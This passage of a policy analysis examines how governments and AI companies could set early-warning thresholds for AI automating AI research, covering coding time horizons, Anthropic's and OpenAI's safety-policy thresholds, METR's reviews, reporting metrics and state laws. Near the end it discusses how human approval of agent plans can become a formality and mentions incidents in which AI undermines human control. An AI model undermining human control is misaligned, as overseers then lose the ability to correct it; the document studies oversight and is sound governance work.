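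Greenblatt gives a reason to expect early acceleration. As he understands it, much of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on clever ideas. An extremely fast engineer with mediocre taste would be very useful for this research, and AI might resemble such an engineer if its taste improved moderately. People would still supply the ideas and some of the taste, while AI did up to months of work on its own.

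The definition of an automated coder makes a late alarm more likely. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether AI could make software development 10 or 100 times as fast before a company could do without its engineers. In principle, it could. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding almost instantly but can't do the other 5% at all. By Amdahl's law, coding goes 20 times as fast. But the company would still need its engineers to finish any project that involved the last 5%, so an alarm set to go off at an automated coder wouldn't go off.

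AI's research judgment could lag far behind its coding skill even if research accelerates early. Research could go twice as fast in 2026 and still need people to choose the experiments in 2032. A coding-based warning would then come years before full automation, but too late to warn of the acceleration.

### Lower lines and false alarms

A government can gain time by setting the line lower. The table shows how many months of usable warning each of three possible lines would give, with each line based on a 50% time horizon on METR's tasks. As before, it allows 3 months to detect the crossing and 12 months to act.

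| Coding line | When AI crosses it | Research at twice the old pace, October 2026 | Research without people, end of 2027 | AI R&D parity, early 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work day (8 hours) | Early 2026 | −7 | 7 | 44 |
| One work week (40 hours) | Around November 2026 | −16 | −2 | 35 |
| One work month (about 170 hours) | Around June 2027, if the trend continues | −23 | −9 | 28 |

The October date assumes that METR's estimate is right. The end of 2027 is the latest date consistent with the forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, and early 2031 is Greenblatt's median for parity. AI has already crossed two of the three lines. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, only a warning at the lowest line would have given the government enough time to prepare. If parity comes in early 2031, a government that acted on that same warning would be ready 44 months early.

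In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long AI would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to pass each of their milestones on the way to a superhuman coder. The first milestone is completing month-long projects with tests supplied. From there, the median estimates for the remaining steps add up to 24.5 months for Lifland, 16.6 for Jurkovic and 61.9 for two professional forecasters at FutureSearch. At twice the 2024 pace, a warning set at that lower milestone would come about 8 to 31 months before a superhuman coder.

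A government could instead track how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that coding at AI companies was twice as fast with AI, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every 5 months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20. At that rate, the speed-up would reach 5 after two doublings, or 10 months, and 20 after log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months. A warning triggered at 5 would therefore come about 11 months before the automated coder.

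The speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An alarm set at 3x would have gone off if the government had relied on the survey, but not if it had relied on the study.

Other false alarms would come from the choice of tasks. Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 AI's horizon on easy-to-verify software projects was already between a month and several years. A government that set its warning threshold at one month and measured it on such projects would have been alerted that spring, although Greenblatt's agents were still poor at choosing which research ideas to investigate. A reader of his post suggests that many of these projects are long only because they contain a lot of work,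 which a large team could finish even if each person worked for just a few days and knew little about the rest. Measured by the time each person would need, the reader thinks, AI's horizon on them may be closer to a few days or a week. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful the code is, as METR found when it had maintainers review patches that had passed their tests.

Requiring greater reliability would prevent some of these false alarms. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If AI failed at random with the same small probability at each step, the 50% horizon would be only ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 times the 90% horizon. Greenblatt's explanation for the much larger gap is that some tasks include a part that AI tends to find hard,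 which he thinks may depend on ideas or taste. If so, a 90% threshold would delay the alarm until AI could handle more of the judgment in these tasks, leaving less time before AI could do the rest of the research.

The number of false alarms a government should accept depends on how much harm they do. If acting too early does a tenth as much harm as acting too late, the government should act whenever the chance of the event before its next opportunity to act is above 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. Greenblatt's 19% chance of parity by the end of 2027 would be enough. If acting too early does half as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%, and the government should wait, given the same forecast.

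## How companies' own warning thresholds worked in 2026

AI companies already set warning thresholds for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its best public model was below its threshold for automated research. By November, it had rewritten the threshold and decided that it had met the new one.

### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in effect since July 8, the company meets its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires three things:

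- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years. Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of this, since in Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor alone makes software progress only 1.46 times as fast. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April which doubling it meant, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could refer to either.

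To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year until 2024 and 15 points in 2025, with little of the increase due to AI. If the 2025 pace lasted for at least three generations, the threshold would be 30 points a year, not 20.

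Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI caused its speed-up in 2025. METR's estimate of a doubled pace uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its reference period, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic met the threshold. But Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and thought Anthropic had met it.

The replacement test covers both coding and research judgment, since a company can't replace its research scientists with AI until the AI can choose the experiments. The acceleration test measures overall speed, so a doubling that came entirely from better coding would count. Neither test is a warning based specifically on coding, but Anthropic's policy used to include something closer to one.

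### February: a survey of 16 employees

In the policy's first year, Anthropic based its autonomy tests on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it defined two levels for AI research. The lower level was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came close enough to this level that Anthropic had trouble ruling out that the model had reached it.

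The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the automated tests, meaning that its scores were too high to show it was below the threshold. One test measured how much the model could speed up low-level code for AI chips. SmarterX reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, far above the 300-fold mark that represented 40 hours of human work.

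Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 had met its warning threshold. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The same employees estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%.

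METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, all of them would have chosen that answer, and the result would have been unanimously in favor of safety. Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misread the question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but one of the five never directly answered the question as intended. Nobody followed up with the people whose answers implied low risk.

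METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, namely its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of science. Months of public use provide good evidence, but that evidence isn't available when a company first switches on a new model.

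The review was also late. METR began on March 6 and sent Anthropic its finished versions on April 27. Anthropic had been using the more capable Mythos Preview internally since February 24, so the model METR reviewed was already out of date when it began. METR stated that its conclusions didn't cover Mythos.

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that risk was low because AI couldn't fully automate research. It said that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could become massively faster even if people still chose the overall direction. It recommended that Anthropic report measures that change earlier, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on each research input.

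By then, Anthropic had replaced the threshold. It completely rewrote its policy on February 24, two weeks after saying that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the entry-level threshold, and the current version has no threshold at that level. There was a reasonable case for dropping a test that depended on a subjective survey. But the lower level was the one that could have served as an early warning, and Anthropic removed it just as it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached it. Anthropic acknowledges that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions.

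### August: just under two

Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

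METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to only 11 days of progress at the old pace, and no available method can measure research speed that precisely. "Less than 2" accurately described the central estimate, but "about 2" would have been much more informative to the public.

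METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not, so this isn't a clear case of a company denying that it had crossed a threshold. The evidence was close to the threshold, and the public version of the report did not include how close it was.

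METR published its view on November 5, nearly four months after the date the view applied to. Anthropic had continued to develop stronger models in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that one of them appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company didn't intend to release it, so a government that tested only released models would have missed it.

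### November: met on expectation

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US companies that do so must file a prospectus describing the risks to their business. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
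| November 2 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The day before the last filing, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model wasn't close to being able to replace its research staff. These statements are compatible with the filing because the acceleration test concerns the pace of progress across models and allows for expected progress.

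Allowing for expectations is sensible because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. A warning based on forecasts can come sooner, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions to METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

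The threshold also didn't require Anthropic to slow down. Once it is reached, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, do ambitious security research, and check its models' behavior systematically. Some of this work started much earlier, with the security projects under way by April. Anthropic also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, including that companies make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use their models to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't commit to meeting those standards alone, because it thinks less careful companies would then set the pace.

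### OpenAI's thresholds and its research intern

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold mostly measures coding and other engineering, so a model could reach it without producing any new ideas.

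A model reaches the "Critical" level if it meets either of two tests. The first is being a superhuman research scientist, which requires judgment as well as coding. The second, which OpenAI labels a lagging indicator, is met if AI produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the test. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would be far below this fivefold speedup.

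On September 6, OpenAI declared that it had built an automated research intern, which was a company goal rather than a warning threshold. Meeting the goal depends on how well AI carries out tasks that someone else has defined, so it is closer to a threshold for coding skill than to a test of judgment. OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements and added that its people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

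Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI's figure measures effort, so it would be the same even if half of the agents' work had to be thrown away.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he hoped that AI companies would voluntarily slow down until they shared a minimum standard of safety. He also wanted voluntary policies like the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory, enforced by auditors and governments. OpenAI celebrated an internal milestone while its chief scientist treated the same trend as a reason for caution. Because the milestone had no consequences attached, readers of the announcement had to choose between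 those two responses themselves.

### When a coding line would have gone off

Anthropic's tests allow an estimate of how a warning based only on coding would have performed. The table compares three thresholds with July 15, when METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly met its acceleration test, and November 10, when Anthropic announced that it had.

| Coding line | When AI crossed it | Months before July 15 | Months before November 10 |
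|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour horizon on METR's tasks | August 2025, with GPT-5 | 11 | 15 |
| 40 hours of human work on Anthropic's chip-code test | February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 9 |
| 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks | Around November 2026 | −4 | 0 |

The last two thresholds are both set at 40 hours, but models reached one nine months before the other. Making chip code faster is an ideal task for an AI because it can time each version and keep the best one. METR's suite covers a much wider range of work, and it put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If a law set its threshold at "40 hours of coding" without naming the test, lawyers could disagree by nine months about when a model had crossed it.

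A government that needed three months to detect a crossing and twelve to act would have been ready by November 10 only if it had used the two-hour line. Few people in 2025 would have treated a two-hour coding task as grounds for emergency legislation. The line looks well placed in hindsight, but nobody had a way to derive it in advance.

### Watching the speed of research directly

A government that fears acceleration could measure it instead of coding skill. This would capture every cause, including better coding, better judgment and agents that run more experiments. The main drawback is delay. Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises 12 points a year, and any one model's score could be wrong by 3 points. If the pace doubles, new models pull ahead of the old trend by one point a month, so their lead takes six months to reach twice the possible error. If models also take three months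 to train and test, the government finds out after nine months.

Measuring earlier in the process can shorten this delay. Anthropic's leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 in the summer. Estimates based on benchmark scores caught up later. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's published estimate in late September was a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that the benchmark index reached about 1.9 only in METR's November assessment, which included unreleased models. This suggests that the early indicator led by three or four months, though it is a single case and the measures aren't identical.

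The speed of progress can also mislead. It rises if a company buys more chips or hires more people, so a government would need data on both to tell whether AI caused the increase. It can also stay flat while AI takes over the work if the remaining ideas are getting harder to find. The measures that change first, such as the efficiency of a company's training methods, are the ones it most wants to hide from competitors, so public warnings will tend to be late even when the company knows early.

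### Interventions, planning and tests of judgment

How often people have to step in shows how far agents can work alone. People still stepped in on over half of OpenAI's longer successful tasks. This measure could give fairly early warning of full automation, because interventions should become rare on long tasks before a company stops employing researchers. It is a poor warning of acceleration, because an agent that needs help twice a day can still save its user a week of work.

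The way a company counts interventions greatly affects how independent its agents appear. Suppose agents used to need help once every three hours of human-equivalent work and now need it once every six. If researchers have also moved from three-hour to six-hour tasks, the average is still one intervention per task, so the doubling in independence doesn't show up. The opposite error, which is more dangerous, occurs when researchers get tired of checking and interventions fall even though the agents are no better.

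The share of planning that people hand over is a more direct sign that AI is taking on research judgment. OpenAI found this share to be minimal, but it measured the share by counting text, and plans are short. A better measure would be the number of experiments that an agent proposed and a person approved unchanged, weighted by the computing power each used. That number would probably rise first for experiments that use little computing power, which might give a year or more of notice before a company let AI allocate computing power for its largest runs. There could be very little notice if the company changed its habits all at once after one good model.

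Human approval can become a formality. If a research lead accepts 98 of every 100 plans from an agent, the agent is effectively making nearly all the decisions, even though official records list a person as making every one. A company could test for this by occasionally inserting a plan with a known flaw and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

Tests of judgment could provide an even earlier warning, because they measure what AI can do before anyone lets it do that work. But in the autumn of 2026, a government that set its warning threshold at "as good as human experts" would have gotten opposite results from two such tests. AI would have met the threshold on *TasteVal*, which tests the design of small experiments, but not on TASTE, which tests the choice between research proposals. A government would need several tests, and it would have to decide beforehand which ones counted.

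### Metrics that companies could report

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March, Chan and colleagues propose metrics based on how companies spend money, use staff and make decisions. They don't think any single metric is reliable alone. For example, they would worry most if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI's work. The table gives an assessment of the metrics most relevant to early warning.

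| Metric | What it could detect | How early | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital instead of staff | AI replacing labor | Early, because spending comes before results | Changes in chip prices move it too |
| How a company divides its computing power | A shift toward experiments | Early, if the company reacts quickly to faster researchers | Research computing was growing anyway |
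| How researchers spend their time | Which parts of the job AI has taken over | Early for coding, later for judgment | People may spend the time they save on more code |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Companies handing over control | Before AI uses the permission | Staff may give informal permission that no list records |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | AI taking over research judgment | Late for acceleration, early for full automation | People may approve whatever the AI suggests |
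| Staff surveys | Gains that nobody has measured yet | Within weeks | People judge their own speed-up badly |
| Number of researchers | AI replacing whole jobs | Late | A company may keep hiring while AI does most of the work |

Spending shows how fast such a metric can change. Daily AI use rose from about $600 to $2,400 in about three months. If OpenAI's median researcher costs the company $2,000 a day, that increase raised AI's share of the combined cost from 23% to 55%, excluding the computing power for experiments. But these figures use list prices, and cheaper models could lower the share even as agents did more of the work.

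Chan and colleagues also propose randomized trials that compare people with AI on the same research tasks. Trials separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips far better than surveys do, but they are slow. A trial that takes four months to set up and run would finish after the company had moved on to another model, as happened with METR's review of Opus 4.6.

Some of this reporting has begun. OpenAI organized its November report around measures such as the cost of agents relative to human labor, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments and a capability index. OpenAI chose these measures itself and can stop publishing them at any time. Companies would have the strongest reason to skip a report when it showed a falling success rate or a jump in speed, which are the results governments would find most useful.

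### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to publish frameworks. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

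None of these duties requires a company to report how fast its research is going, how often people intervene, or which decisions it leaves to AI. California's summaries come closest, because they concern internal use. But the law defines catastrophic risk through specific harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so a doubling of research speed doesn't qualify by itself. Anthropic also keeps its scaling policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with SB 53, so California can't assume that the policy's research threshold is part of what it enforces.

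Anthropic made its key disclosure in an amended prospectus, under securities law meant to protect investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that isn't selling shares to the public has no prospectus to amend, and even Anthropic's included no figure for the acceleration. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence METR couldn't publish.

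Chan and colleagues suggest a more routine solution, in which governments set up confidential reporting of a few metrics: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI undermines human control, and how companies divide their computing power and research spending. Confidentiality would remove much of the reason for redactions. They suggest that governments might receive only industry totals, which companies would accept more easily, but totals can hide a change at a single company, which a warning is meant to reveal. If one of four companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 25%.
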